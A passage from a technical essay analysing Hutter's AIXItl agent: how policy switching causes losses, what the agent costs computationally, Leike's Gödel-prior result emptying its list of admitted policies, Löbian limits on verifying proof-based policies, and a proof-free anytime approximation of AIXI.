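| 2 | 1 | 4 | Gather | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | Gather | 2 |

AIXItl earns 4 in total, less than the 10 that the crop policy would have earned on its own or the 6 that the berry policy would have earned. Every claim the two policies make is valid, and the theorem still holds because AIXItl's own claims of 10, 4 and 2 are never lower than either policy's. However, its first claim of 10 exceeds the 4 it goes on to earn, so AIXItl violates the condition it imposes on its candidates.

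This can happen because VA(p) does not connect a policy's claims in different cycles. The crop policy might contain a stored estimate for the opening situation and have to estimate from scratch everywhere else. In this environment, it could instead subtract the rewards received since then from its old claim. That is not safe in general, because a claim is a bound on an average over possible futures. An even chance of 10 or nothing supports a claim of 5, but if a later percept makes the bad outcome more likely, 5 may be too high.

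A stricter condition would prevent the loss. Each claim could be no higher than the expected reward in the current cycle plus the policy's expected next claim, with both expectations taken under ξ. The crop policy could then claim 10 at the start only if it also claimed 10 in cycle 2, in which case AIXItl would complete the harvest. Otherwise it could claim at most 1 at the start, and AIXItl would gather berries throughout and earn 6. Whenever AIXItl switched policies, the new policy's claim would be at least as high as the old one's. By backward induction from the last cycle, AIXItl's own value would then never be lower than its claim. Hutter does not impose this condition, which would exclude policies whose estimates are good in some cycles and poor in others.

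Step 3 can also make a policy's reward fall short of its claim, because the proof in step 1 concerns the program without its timer. Suppose t is one million and the crop policy needs two million steps in cycle 2 to work out how to tend the crop. Its claim of 10 in cycle 1 is valid for the original program, but the timer stops the program in cycle 2, so the version that AIXItl runs may never harvest anything. The theorem does not guarantee that AIXItl will match this program, which is too slow, but AIXItl still follows it in cycle 1. Searching for proofs about the programs with their timers attached would avoid this problem.

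Hutter lists the difficulty with switching among the limitations of AIXItl. A policy may steer the environment into a situation that only it can handle, so a policy that replaces it may be unable to continue what it began. He compares this to taking over another player's chess game, which is usually hard, whereas replacing the player between games is easy. He expects no problem in environments of independent episodes, and perhaps none in environments whose parts are only loosely connected. The crop example fits this view, because switching does damage only between planting and harvest.

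He also likens AIXItl to a person who considers several possible reactions, estimates their consequences and picks the best. In his view, AIXItl is inferior to human thinking only in computation time, not in the quality of its outputs. This is too favourable, since the crop example shows that its actions can be worse too. A person who has planted a crop for the harvest would not normally abandon it just because a second estimate was less complete than the first.

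### What AIXItl costs

With l = 20 and t = 10^6, AIXItl needs about 2^20 · 10^6, or 10^12, steps per cycle. At a billion steps per second, choosing one action would take about 17 minutes, which is slow but possible. Unlike in model-bounded AIXI, this time does not grow with the horizon or the number of possible percepts.

However, 20 bits is less than three letters of ordinary text, so a competent agent is unlikely to fit. For programs of up to one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, the factor 2^l is about 10^2408. Hutter calls the factor unreasonably large but accepts it as a known drawback of methods that run every program.

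The setup takes far more computation. With n = 1,000, checking all the strings takes about 1,000² · 2^1000, or 10^307, steps. At a billion steps per second, this would take about 10^298 seconds, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The agent would have to act for about 10^295 cycles before it had used as much computation for acting as for the setup.

Even n = 1,000 is probably too small. The last line of a proof of VA(p) is VA(p) itself, which contains the whole program p, so the proof is always longer than p. The statement must also refer to ξ, and therefore to a universal Turing machine. A thousand bits is 125 characters of ordinary text, which leaves little room for the statement and none for a substantial argument. Hutter expects n to be typically much larger than l, and concedes that the setup makes the time bound per cycle less significant in practice.

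Hutter uses code-breaking to show what the setup could achieve in principle. The RSA cipher uses a public key that is the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who knows the primes can decrypt messages quickly. If l is large enough, some program on AIXItl's list has one of the primes written into it. With enough setup time, AIXItl could find the factors once and then decrypt every message easily. Hutter adds that no practical setup time would be enough.

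AIXItl is a short program despite the computation it requires. It consists of a fixed amount of code for checking proofs and running other programs, plus the three numbers l, t and n. The product of the values above is 2 × 10^10, whose base-2 logarithm is about 34, so specifying all three takes only a few dozen bits. The search takes so long because AIXItl starts with no information about which policies are good. Hutter suggests replacing blind enumeration with better theorem provers and genetic algorithms, but he thinks that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality will almost certainly be very difficult.

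### Good policies that AIXItl overlooks

The theorem gives no guarantee about a policy that acts well but makes low claims. For example, a strong chess program scores each position to help it choose moves. But the score is not a lower bound on expected reward under ξ, and turning it into one could take far longer than choosing the move. If the program can justify only a claim of 0, AIXItl will prefer a weak player that can justify a small positive claim.

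Hutter acknowledges this limitation. He doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a policy can find good actions without any process of justification, but he admits that it may be impossible to turn this process into a reasonable value estimate in a reasonable time. For example, a player may have good reasons for a move, such as a pattern that usually leads to a win, without being able to derive from them a provable lower bound on the true value.

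Along with policies that exaggerate, step 1 of AIXItl excludes policies whose claims are high and valid but have no short enough proof of validity. In some cases every proof is longer than n, and a larger n would help. In others VA(p) is true but the axiom system cannot prove it, so no amount of setup time is enough.

The only option in such a case is to rewrite the policy. A version with a built-in check may be easy to prove valid even if the original is not. But the check uses some of the l bits and t steps, and the policy's claimed value is set to 0 whenever the check fails. The revised policy may therefore be admissible and still lose to a worse one.

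### Two agents under one name

Many descriptions of AIXItl describe model-bounded AIXI instead. The online forum LessWrong defines AIXItl as a version of AIXI that "only considers hypotheses of length l that run for less than time t", and the same definition appears on the Alignment Forum under Eliezer Yudkowsky's name. But the bounds in AIXItl apply to policies, not to hypotheses, which are programs that might be the environment. Katayama's comparison of AIXItl with UCAI depends on the same mistake.

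| | Model-bounded AIXI | AIXItl |
|---|---|---|
| What l and t limit | Environment models | Policies, including their value estimators |
| Environments that count towards value | Only those within the bounds | All programs in ξ |
| How the agent chooses | Exhaustive look-ahead | Highest claim among admitted policies |
| Memory between cycles | None | Each policy keeps its notes |
| Time per cycle | Grows exponentially with the horizon | About 2^l · t |
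| Proof search | None | About n² · 2^n steps, once |

In the earlier example with l = 3, model-bounded AIXI had no model left after Right gave rewards of 1 and then 0, because the bound excluded program C, the true environment. AIXItl's length bound does not remove C from ξ, so after the same history C still has a weight of 1/32, and a policy that now goes Left has a value of 0.4/32 = 0.0125 for the next cycle. If AIXItl has admitted a policy that goes Left and can justify claiming this value, it will prefer that policy to one that goes Right, whose value is 0.

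Hutter's notation may have contributed to the confusion. In his 2000 and 2001 reports, he calls the policy-selecting agent AIξ with superscripts t and l. In the 2003 text, he gives that symbol to the model-bounded agent and calls the policy-selecting agent AIXItl. The abstract of the December 2000 report also says the agent is superior to any other agent bounded by time t and "space l", but l in that report is the length of a program. A short program can still use a lot of memory, because it can write up to t symbols in t steps. Hutter's web page for his 2004 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* repeats the phrase "space l".

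The misunderstanding about memory persists in more recent work. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) returns to the theory after twenty years and covers practical approximations that learn and plan by faster methods. Catt's doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adapts that textbook's opening chapter. The adapted chapter describes AIXItl in two sentences, as a resource-constrained version of AIXI that runs in time O(t), uses space O(l) and converges to AIXI. It doesn't mention the value claims or the proofs.

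The time given in this description is correct only for a single cycle, and only if l is treated as a constant, which hides the factor 2^l. The space given is wrong for the algorithm in the theorem, because AIXItl has to store the working notes of every admitted program between cycles. There may be about 2^l of these programs, each with its own tape. With l = 20, this could mean about a million tapes, which do not fit into memory proportional to 20 bits.

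A comment in the forum thread *Both AIXI and AIXItl will at some point drop an anvil* describes AIXItl as containing a "magical" theorem prover, which shows that policies never overestimate the reward they will obtain. This is true of each policy as long as the agent keeps following it and the timer does not interrupt it, but not of AIXItl itself, which can abandon a policy before obtaining the estimated reward.

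## Choosing the axiom system, and why convergence can fail

AIXItl admits a policy p only after finding a proof of VA(p), the statement that p never overestimates its own value. The policies it can admit depend on its axiom system and on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Hutter expected AIXItl to approach AIXI as its bounds grow. A version of this holds for an ordinary machine and suitable axioms, but Leike constructed a machine on which AIXItl never admits any policy.

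### Hutter's argument for convergence

The argument concerns the optimal value V*, the highest value any policy can achieve under ξ after a given history. As in VA(p), Hutter does not divide this value by the total weight of the programs that fit the history. A program can then approach V* from below by running all environment programs in parallel and repeatedly computing the best plan for those that have produced output so far. Because rewards are never negative, new output can raise a plan's total but never lower it.

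Hutter uses this procedure to define a sequence of policies p_1, p_2, …. In each cycle, p_i runs the procedure for i steps, then claims the highest total found and takes the first action of the plan that achieves it. As i grows, the claim rises to V* after every history. The policies are short because they differ only in the number i, and even a trillion takes only 40 bits. Hutter states that VA(p_i) is provable for all of them.

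He does not spell out why this would make AIXItl converge, but the reasoning is short. Suppose AIXItl has admitted p_i, whose claim after the current history is δ below V*. AIXItl follows the policy s with the highest claim, which may or may not be p_i. Then

$$V^*-\delta\;=\;w^{p_i}\;\le\;w^{s}\;\le\;V^{s}\;\le\;V^*$$

because s has the highest claim, its claim is valid, and no policy exceeds the optimum. The policy AIXItl follows is therefore within δ of the best possible value, and δ shrinks to zero as the bounds increase.

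In the three-program example with a horizon of one, AIXItl went Right because program A was too slow for the Left policy to claim its full value of 0.1625. AIXItl must go Left once t is large enough for some policy that goes Left to claim more than 0.15625, the value of Right, because no valid claim for Right can exceed that value.

Larger bounds also remove the losses from switching between policies. AIXItl abandoned its crop in cycle 2 because the crop policy's claim fell from 10 to 1. With enough time, some policy also has a claim of nearly 10 in cycle 2, so AIXItl tends the crop and harvests it. Over a finite lifetime only finitely many histories are possible, and the total loss across all of them shrinks to zero as the bounds grow.

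The bounds needed may differ from cycle to cycle. A policy p_i that comes close to V* early on may fall far short later, when histories are longer. Hutter considers this harmless because AIXItl can select a different policy in every cycle. But with fixed bounds the list of policies is finite, so an agent that lives long enough may reach a point where all the claims on its list are poor. Hutter expects AIXItl's behavior to converge to AIXI's "in some sense". One such sense is convergence in value under ξ, which follows from the argument above when the lifetime is finite. The actions need not converge where two of them have exactly the same value.

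### Why the policies must store their plans

One step in this argument needs correction. VA(p) compares a policy's claim with the value of its own later behavior, but p_i's claim is an estimate of V*. If p_i recalculates from scratch in every cycle, it may not follow the plan on which it based an earlier claim.

In the crop example, p_i can claim more than it earns. In cycle 1, it simulates planting, tending and harvesting, and claims 10. In cycle 2, it has to read the history first, so its i steps may run out before the simulation reaches the harvest. If they do, the best total it has found is 4, from gathering berries twice, so it gathers in cycles 2 and 3. It then earns 4 after claiming 10, so VA(p_i) is false, and no sound axiom system (one that proves only true statements) can prove it.

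Hutter's description does not mention this problem, but it is easy to repair. Policies can keep data between cycles, so p_i can store its plan and the environment programs that support it. It should replace the plan only with one that earns at least as much across the environment programs it has found. If AIXItl takes another policy's action and the history no longer follows the plan, p_i makes a new plan for the new history. Whatever p_i does next is then worth at least as much as continuing the old plan. Backward induction from the last cycle shows that p_i's value never falls below its claim. The stored plan does not count towards the length bound l, because p_i writes it on its tape while running.

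With this repair, VA(p_i) is true. Proving it in the axiom system also requires a proof that the universal machine runs p_i as intended in every cycle. PA can prove this for an ordinary machine, whose rules are simple and never change. Leike's construction is designed to break this part of the proof.

### The Gödel prior

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent axiom system of the kind described earlier cannot prove its own consistency. We can express PA's consistency as a statement about a program, the contradiction search, which lists all the consequences of PA one after another and halts if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the search never halts, but PA cannot prove that it never halts.

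Leike builds the search into a universal machine U′. He scales rewards so that no policy has a value above 1. In cycle k, U′ handles every program as follows:

1. Run the contradiction search for k steps.
2. If the search has found a contradiction, output a claim of 2.
3. Otherwise, run the program exactly as the ordinary machine U would.

He calls the resulting mixture the Gödel prior. His Theorem 5.8 states that if PA is consistent, AIXItl with PA as its axiom system admits no policy on U′, whatever the values of t, l and n. The proof has four steps.

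1. The search never halts, so U′ gives the same output as U for every program and every input. It is therefore a universal machine.
2. PA can analyse how U′ works. It can prove that if the search halts, every program claims 2 from some cycle on. It can also prove that no value exceeds 1. PA therefore proves the statement "if the search halts, then VA(p) is false for every p".
3. Suppose PA also proved VA(p) for some program p. Combining this with the previous statement, PA would prove that the search never halts.
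4. That would be a proof of PA's consistency in PA, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PA therefore proves VA(p) for no program at all.

The result applies even to a policy that always claims 0. Its claims are obviously valid on an ordinary machine, but PA cannot prove that U′ will never replace the 0 with a 2.

With no policy on its list, AIXItl has nothing to select in step 6 of its algorithm and takes no action. Hutter's optimality theorem is still true, but it guarantees nothing because it covers only programs p for which VA(p) has a proof, and there are none.

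The Gödel prior does not affect AIXI itself. U and U′ give every environment program the same length and output, so they define the same universal mixture and the same values, and only the proofs differ. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) makes a related point about prediction. The exact universal mixtures of two machines come to agree in the long run, which is a common reason for not worrying about the choice of machine. This reason does not extend to computable approximations, which may disagree forever if they are based on different machines.

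### How far the result reaches

Adding PA's consistency as an axiom solves the problem on U′, because the stronger system proves that the search never halts and hence that U′ always behaves like U. Any proof of VA(p) for U then works for U′ with a short addition. But on another machine that searches for contradictions in the stronger system, the list is empty again. Leike notes that his proof applies to every formal system that cannot prove its own consistency.

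So for each suitable axiom system, an adversary who knows the axioms can pick a machine that empties the list and defeats AIXItl. No machine of this type defeats every axiom system, because the statement that the machine behaves like an ordinary one is true and can serve as an axiom. A designer who knows the machine in advance can therefore choose axioms that suit it.

The proof also requires the policies to run on U′. Leike does not consider an agent that runs its policies on U and uses U′ only to define ξ, but the theorem would not apply to such an agent. U′ could no longer overwrite a policy's claim, so PA could prove that a policy which always claims 0 is valid. PA could also prove that Hutter's policies p_i are valid, because they count only the rewards found in simulations of U′, and PA can prove that these simulations are correct.

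### Checking claims one cycle at a time

Leike points out that PA can prove that U and U′ agree in any particular cycle. For cycle 1,000, the proof goes through the first 1,000 steps of the contradiction search and shows that it has not halted. But PA cannot prove that U and U′ agree in every cycle, and VA(p) is a claim about every cycle. Neither Hutter nor Leike examines whether AIXItl could avoid the problem by checking claims cycle by cycle.

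Hutter allows policies to include checks on their own claims, but these checks do not make VA(p) provable on U′. The machine would output 2 after a contradiction whatever the policy had checked, and PA cannot prove that this never happens.

Instead of searching for proofs during setup, AIXItl could look in each cycle for a proof that a policy's current claim is no higher than its value after the current history. With a finite horizon, that value depends on a limited number of future cycles, and PA can prove that U′ behaves normally in all of them. With an infinite horizon, a policy can still claim a valid lower bound by counting only the rewards from a limited number of cycles. Policies with good claims can then pass the check, even on U′.

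This version takes far more computation because AIXItl would have to repeat the proof search, of about n² · 2^n steps, in every cycle. On any machine, a fixed n would also eventually become too small, because the statement to be proved contains the whole history.

The problem is easier to solve for an agent with a known lifetime. If the agent lives for 1,000 cycles, VA(p) only has to cover those cycles, and a single proof can include the 1,000 steps of the contradiction search. AIXItl can then find all its proofs during the setup, as before. The Gödel prior is a problem only for agents whose claims must be valid over an unlimited number of cycles.

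### Whether such machines are unnatural

Leike thinks we should consider U′ unnatural, along with two other machines that he uses against AIXI itself. He and Hutter had already described those two in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

One choice of universal machine produces the indifference prior. Each of the machine's programs begins with a fixed-length string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions before the rest of the program reads them. All such strings have the same weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of outcomes. An agent with a finite lifetime then has no reason to prefer one action over another.

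The other produces the dogmatic prior, which favours environments that give zero reward forever once the agent departs from a chosen policy π. AIXI then follows π for as long as it expects more than a small amount ε of reward from doing so. Because it never departs from π, it never discovers that departing would have been harmless.

To exclude such machines, one could demand short compilers. A compiler is the extra code that lets one machine run another machine's programs. Leike gives upper bounds on the compiler lengths for his three machines, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on the ordinary machine U and m is the number of cycles the indifference prior covers:

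| Machine | Bits needed to run it on U | Bits needed to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel prior | K(U) + K(PA) + constant | 0 |

For an agent that lives for 100 cycles, running ordinary programs takes up to 100 extra bits under the indifference prior, but only 10 under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.001. It takes none under the Gödel prior, because every ordinary program runs on U′ unchanged. A compiler that runs U′ programs on an ordinary machine has to describe PA, but PA's axioms take only a few lines. Limiting compiler length would therefore be a poor way to exclude U′.

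Leike also objects that any such limit only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. He reports that in 2010 Müller tried to avoid choosing one by looking for a stable distribution over all universal machines, based on how likely they are to simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Hutter, in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), calls identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest.

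AIXItl's designer can avoid the Gödel prior without solving this problem. The dogmatic and indifference priors change the weights of environments, so rejecting them requires judging which weights are reasonable. U′ gives environments the same weights as U, so the designer can replace it with U without changing any belief or value. The Gödel prior is good evidence against a general convergence theorem for AIXItl, but weak evidence that an AIXItl built on an ordinary programming language would fail.

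### Normalised and unnormalised value

Unlike Hutter's, Leike's version of VA(p) uses the normalised value, the value divided by the total weight of the programs that fit the history. The division does not change the true ranking of policies, but it affects which claims are provable, so it can make AIXItl choose the wrong action even on an ordinary machine.

To see how, suppose we add a program D to the three-program example and no other programs exist. D is 3 bits long, so its weight is 1/8. It runs the contradiction search, and if the search halts, D gives a reward of 1 for Right and 0 for Left. In fact the search never halts, so D contributes nothing to any value. Left still has the higher unnormalised value, 0.1625 compared with 0.15625 for Right. Dividing both by 13/32, the total weight of A, B and C, gives normalised values of 0.4 for Left and about 0.385 for Right, so Left is also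 better after normalisation.

PA cannot prove that D never replies. This causes no problem with unnormalised values, because a reply could only increase a value. The Left policy can still claim 0.1625 and the Right policy can claim at most 0.15625, so AIXItl goes Left.

With normalised values, a reply from D would raise the total weight to 17/32 without adding to Left's reward, so Left's value would be only 0.1625 ÷ 17/32, or about 0.306. PA cannot prove a higher claim for Left, because such a proof would imply that D never replies. Right's value would be about 0.529 if D replied and about 0.385 if D stayed silent, so PA can prove the lower figure. AIXItl therefore goes Right, because the highest provable claim is about 0.385 for Right and 0.306 for Left. Larger bounds do not help, because no proof of a better claim for Left exists at any length.

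Adding PA's consistency as an axiom would correct this error, but no sound system removes all such shortfalls, because the probability ξ assigns to the next percept, given the history, is not lower semicomputable. Leike gives a short proof of this for bit sequences and credits it to Tom Sterkenburg.

Suppose a program could approach the probability of the next bit from below. We could then build a sequence by repeatedly searching for a continuation after which the program's estimate of the probability of a 1 rises above 1/2, then appending that continuation and a 0. The search always succeeds, because after a long enough run of 1s the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2. The sequence is computable, so by the convergence theorem the probability ξ assigns to the actual next bit must approach 1. But infinitely often the next bit is an appended 0, to which ξ assigns a probability below 1/2.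 This is a contradiction, so no program can approach these probabilities from below.

Neither Hutter nor Leike applies this result to AIXItl, but the step is small. For an agent with a single available action, a horizon of one, and rewards of 0 or 1, the normalised value is the probability that the next reward is 1. If provable claims approached this value after every history, a program could approach it from below by searching for all proofs of VA(p), running the policies and recording the highest claim. This result rules out such a program, so for any sound axiom system there is a history after which every provable claim stays below the normalised value by at least some fixed amount, however large t, l and n become.

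Programs that run forever without replying cause the shortfall, which can be severe. Suppose the programs that fit a long history have a total weight of 1/1000, while these silent programs have a total weight of 1/10. If the axiom system cannot prove any of them silent, its proofs must allow for the possibility that they all fit the history and give no reward. A policy can then claim only about 1 percent of its normalised value. Hutter remarks that leaving out the divisor makes V* lower semicomputable, and his convergence argument depends on this property.

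### Weak, unsound and strong axioms

If an axiom system is sound but weak, AIXItl never accepts a policy that overstates its own value, but it overlooks good policies. For example, PA without its induction axioms can check any finished computation but usually cannot prove statements about all whole numbers. VA(p) is a statement about all cycles, so this system may be unable to prove it even for a good policy.

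PA itself is too weak for some policies. A Goodstein sequence starts from a whole number and follows a simple rule under which it usually grows enormous, but it always reaches zero. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this for every starting number. Suppose that in cycle k an environment program computes the Goodstein sequence for k until it reaches zero, then gives a reward of 1. A policy can correctly add this program's weight to its claim in every cycle without running the program. PA cannot prove that the program replies in every cycle, so it may be unable to justify the larger claim. Set theory, the stronger system used for most mathematics, proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero.

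A consistent axiom system can still prove false claims about a policy's value. One example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is this system, since otherwise PA would prove its own consistency. But the new axiom is then false, so the system is unsound, and it proves that the contradiction search halts. In the example with program D, it therefore proves that D replies and gives reward 1 for Right. The Right policy can then add D's weight of 0.125 to its claimed value, raising it to about 0.281, which exceeds Left's 0.1625.

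The highest provable claims for the two actions in this example are:

| Axiom system | Unnormalised, Left | Unnormalised, Right | Normalised, Left | Normalised, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | 0.163 | 0.156 | 0.306 | 0.385 |
| PA + "PA is consistent" | 0.163 | 0.156 | 0.400 | 0.385 |
| PA + "PA is inconsistent" | 0.163 | 0.281 | 0.306 | 0.529 |

The loss here is small because Right is nearly as good as Left, but the same mechanism can favour a useless action. If D had a weight of 1/4 and rewarded an action that earns nothing under A, B and C, a policy taking that action could claim a value of 0.25 and be selected. Increasing t, l and n would not correct the mistake, because the false proof would remain available. An inconsistent system is worse because it proves every statement. AIXItl would then admit any program within its bounds whose VA(p) has a short enough proof, and would follow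 whichever one claimed the highest value.

A stronger sound system admits more policies and may give shorter proofs, which helps because the setup time doubles with each extra bit of n. But it is hard to know that a system is sound, since no proof within the system can establish this. Missing a good policy limits AIXItl's performance, while a single false axiom can put a bad policy in control. It is therefore better to use a well-tested system, such as PA or set theory, and add only axioms supported by strong independent reasons.

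### Policies that rely on proofs

The Gödel prior requires a peculiar machine, but incompleteness can also exclude policies on an ordinary machine when the policies themselves rely on proofs. Hutter suggests that a policy could try to prove that its claim is valid for the current history, and output 0 if it finds no proof. If the policy uses PA, AIXItl would have to prove VA(p) by reasoning that the policy only makes claims that PA has proved, and that whatever PA proves is true. AIXItl cannot prove the second of these if it also uses PA.

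*Loeb's theorem and computer programs* explains the obstacle with a program called ProofSeeker, which looks for a proof of a given statement A and halts when it finds one. The sentence "if ProofSeeker halts on A, then A is true" is a reflection principle. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that PA proves this sentence only when it can already prove A, even though the sentence seems obvious to anyone who trusts the axioms.

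Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "if A is provable, then A is true". Now add the denial of A to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that A is not provable in PA. If PA cannot prove A, then adding the denial of A causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent. Since adding the denial of A to PA leads to a contradiction, PA proves A.

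Suppose a candidate policy p for AIXItl spends more time searching for PA proofs each cycle and outputs the highest claim it has proved. If PA were inconsistent, PA would prove everything, and p would eventually claim an impossible value such as 2. A proof of VA(p) would rule this out and therefore show that PA is consistent. So PA cannot prove VA(p), even though VA(p) is true if PA is sound. Hutter's remark that such policies are easy to verify is wrong in this case.

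Hutter's remark holds for policies that stop at a fixed proof length. If a policy examines only proofs of up to N bits, PA can check each possible proof in turn and confirm the statement it establishes. But the direct version of this argument covers about 2^N cases, which makes it far too long to be useful. The remark also holds for policies that calculate their claims by running environment programs, as p_i does, because PA can prove that a correct simulation gives correct results without assuming anything about its own soundness.

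AIXItl can admit policies with unlimited proof search if it uses a stronger axiom system than they do. For example, the policies could search for proofs in PA, while AIXItl uses PA together with the axiom that PA's proofs of value claims are correct. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes a general result by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that an agent relying on formal proof can trust another agent's reasoning only if that agent uses a strictly weaker system. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* applies the same point to a self-improving AI that tries to verify its own successors. AIXItl could not verify policies that used its own stronger system, and would need another axiom to admit them.

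Leike goes further, calling the axiom system just "another point of failure" and AIXItl needlessly complicated, since a simpler algorithm can approximate AIXI without proofs.

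## Approximating AIXI without proofs

AIXItl needs proofs because it takes its value estimates from the policies themselves, and some of those estimates are too high. Leike's alternative estimates the value of each action directly, by running environment programs for as long as time allows, and then acts on the current estimates. This agent uses no axiom system, so it isn't limited by incompleteness. As its time limit grows, its value gets arbitrarily close to AIXI's on every universal machine, including the one that defines the Gödel prior.

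### An anytime algorithm

Leike only outlines the algorithm, but a proof by Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, supplies most of the details. In every cycle the agent has a time limit and a tolerance δ, which is the loss in value it accepts in a single choice. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Set k to 1 and pick any action as the current choice.
2. Run every environment program of at most k bits for k steps on the actions taken so far, followed by each possible sequence of actions up to k cycles ahead. Drop the programs whose output contradicts the history.
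3. For each available action, look ahead to find the plan with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Each reward counts with the weight of the programs that have printed every percept up to and including it.
4. Divide these totals by the weight of the programs that have reproduced the history and by the discount weight that remains. This puts the estimates on a scale from 0 to 1. If no program has reproduced the history yet, set every estimate to 0.
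5. If some action's estimate exceeds that of the current choice by more than δ, switch to the action with the highest estimate.
6. If time remains, add 1 to k and return to step 2. Otherwise, take the current choice.

Only step 6 uses the resource bound. Each pass is close to a run of Hutter's model-bounded AIXI with the limits on length, time and horizon all set to k. Unlike model-bounded AIXI, whose limits are fixed in advance, this algorithm keeps raising k until it runs out of time.

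The totals in step 3 never fall as k grows, because rewards are never negative. The weight in step 4 never falls either. Each estimate is the ratio of these two quantities, so it can move up or down, but it approaches the true value.

### Why a tie prevents an exact choice

Suppose that δ is 0, so the agent always prefers the action with the highest estimate. It is in its first cycle, only the next reward counts, and every environment program pays 1 for one action and nothing for the other. The programs reply in groups:

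| Pass | Weight of the new replies | Left | Right | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, paying for Left | 0.250 | 0 | Left |
| 2 | 3/8, paying for Right | 0.250 | 0.375 | Right |
| 3 | 3/16, paying for Left | 0.438 | 0.375 | Left |
| 4 | 3/32, paying for Right | 0.438 | 0.469 | Right |
| 5 | 3/64, paying for Left | 0.484 | 0.469 | Left |
| 6 | 3/128, paying for Right | 0.484 | 0.492 | Right |

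If the pattern continues, both estimates approach 1/2, so the two actions have exactly the same value. But the action with the higher estimate changes in every pass, so the choice never converges.

The agent also cannot find out that it faces a tie. After pass 6, Right leads by about 0.008, while programs with a total weight of about 0.023 have not yet produced an output. Left is better if they all reward Left, Right is better if they all reward Right, and the actions tie if the pattern continues. Every later pass leaves the same three possibilities open. The method fails only when the actions are equally good; if their true values differ even slightly, the better action eventually stays in the lead and the agent finds it.

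A positive tolerance solves this problem. With δ = 0.05, the agent starts with Left, switches to Right in pass 2 and returns to Left in pass 3, where Left leads by 0.0625. In pass 4 Right leads by about 0.03, which is less than δ, and all later leads are smaller, so the agent stays with Left.

The agent's choice settles in the same way for any set of actions. Once every estimate is within δ/4 of the true value, the agent switches at most once more, because if an action has the highest estimate after that point, its estimate can never fall more than δ below another's. The action the agent keeps has a true value within δ of the best.

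Leike and Hutter use a rounding rule instead of the margin in step 5. They replace each value with a multiple of ε/2 that lies less than ε/2 away from it, and take the action with the highest rounded value. But if a value lies exactly ε/2 from such a multiple, its estimates may keep crossing that distance, and the rounded value may never settle. The margin avoids this problem.

### Small losses add up

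ε-optimality limits the loss over a policy's whole future. Leike and Hutter's proof, however, shows only that each choice loses less than ε, and an agent makes a choice in every cycle.

Suppose an agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per cycle and can choose Go or Wait. Go gives a reward of 1 in this cycle and every later one. Wait gives no reward now and leaves the same two options for the next cycle. On a scale from 0 to 1, Go has a value of 1, and waiting once before going has a value of 0.99. With δ = 0.02, an agent whose current choice is Wait has no reason to switch, because Go is better by only 0.01. The same holds in every later cycle, so the agent may wait forever and receive no reward, although no single choice loses more than 0.01 in value.

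A smaller tolerance fixes the proof. With a discount of γ per cycle, the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ in this example. If δ is 0.0001, the agent loses at most 0.01, and it goes immediately. With other discounting, the agent can halve its tolerance every cycle, which keeps the total loss below twice the first tolerance.

Leike and Hutter note that ε can shrink towards zero over the agent's life at any computable rate. The agent's value then converges to the optimal value under ξ, so restricting the agent to ε-optimal policies loses little value.

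### Environments that end

Some programs in ξ print a few percepts and then nothing more. We can think of them as environments that end. If the horizon is infinite, there are two ways to count the rewards that such a program pays before it stops. Write γ_k for the discount on the reward in cycle k, and leave out the division in step 4. The value of a policy from cycle t on is then one of the following:

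$$\text{Iterative:}\quad \lim_{m\to\infty}\;\sum_{e_{t:m}}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k r_k\Big)\,\xi(e_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})$$

$$\text{Recursive:}\quad \lim_{m\to\infty}\;\sum_{k=t}^{m}\;\sum_{e_{t:k}}\gamma_k r_k\,\xi(e_{1:k}\mid a_{1:k})$$

The iterative value multiplies the total reward up to cycle m by the weight of the programs that are still printing percepts in cycle m. Hutter's original formula for AIXI has this form. The recursive value multiplies each reward by the weight of the programs that last long enough to print it. It is called recursive because the value of a situation can equivalently be defined as the expected reward in this cycle plus the discounted value of the next situation.

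Leike and Hutter show the difference with an environment that offers two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment. The other gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, and the environment then continues forever with no further reward. An agent that maximises expected reward should take the 1, and the recursive value gives this answer. Under the iterative value, the first action is worth nothing once m reaches 2, because no program that gave the reward of 1 is still running. The agent therefore takes the 0.01, in effect planning as if it were certain to survive forever.

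The iterative value is also harder to approximate, because its estimates no longer rise steadily. More computing time raises them as slow programs produce output, while a longer look-ahead can lower them as programs stop. Suppose a program has given a reward of 1 in each of the first thousand cycles but has not yet printed the next percept. The iterative value counts those rewards if the program is slow, but drops them all if it has stopped. The recursive value counts them either way. Giving programs more time before looking further ahead does not solve the problem for the iterative value, because some programs are slower than any schedule we could compute.

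The recursive value treats the end of an environment as a reward of 0 from then on, so the action it favors depends on where 0 lies on the reward scale. If we add 0.5 to every reward in the example, the first action gives a reward of 1.5 once, while the second gives 0.51 and then 0.5 in every later cycle. With a discount factor of 0.99 per cycle, the second action has a value of about 50, so the agent now prefers to continue. Leike and Hutter note that such shifts are harmless only in environments that are certain to continue. They take no position on whether an agent should believe its environment might end.

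### The arithmetical hierarchy

Computability theory ranks problems that no program can solve by how far they are from being computable. This ranking, called the arithmetical hierarchy, sorts yes-or-no questions by their logical form.

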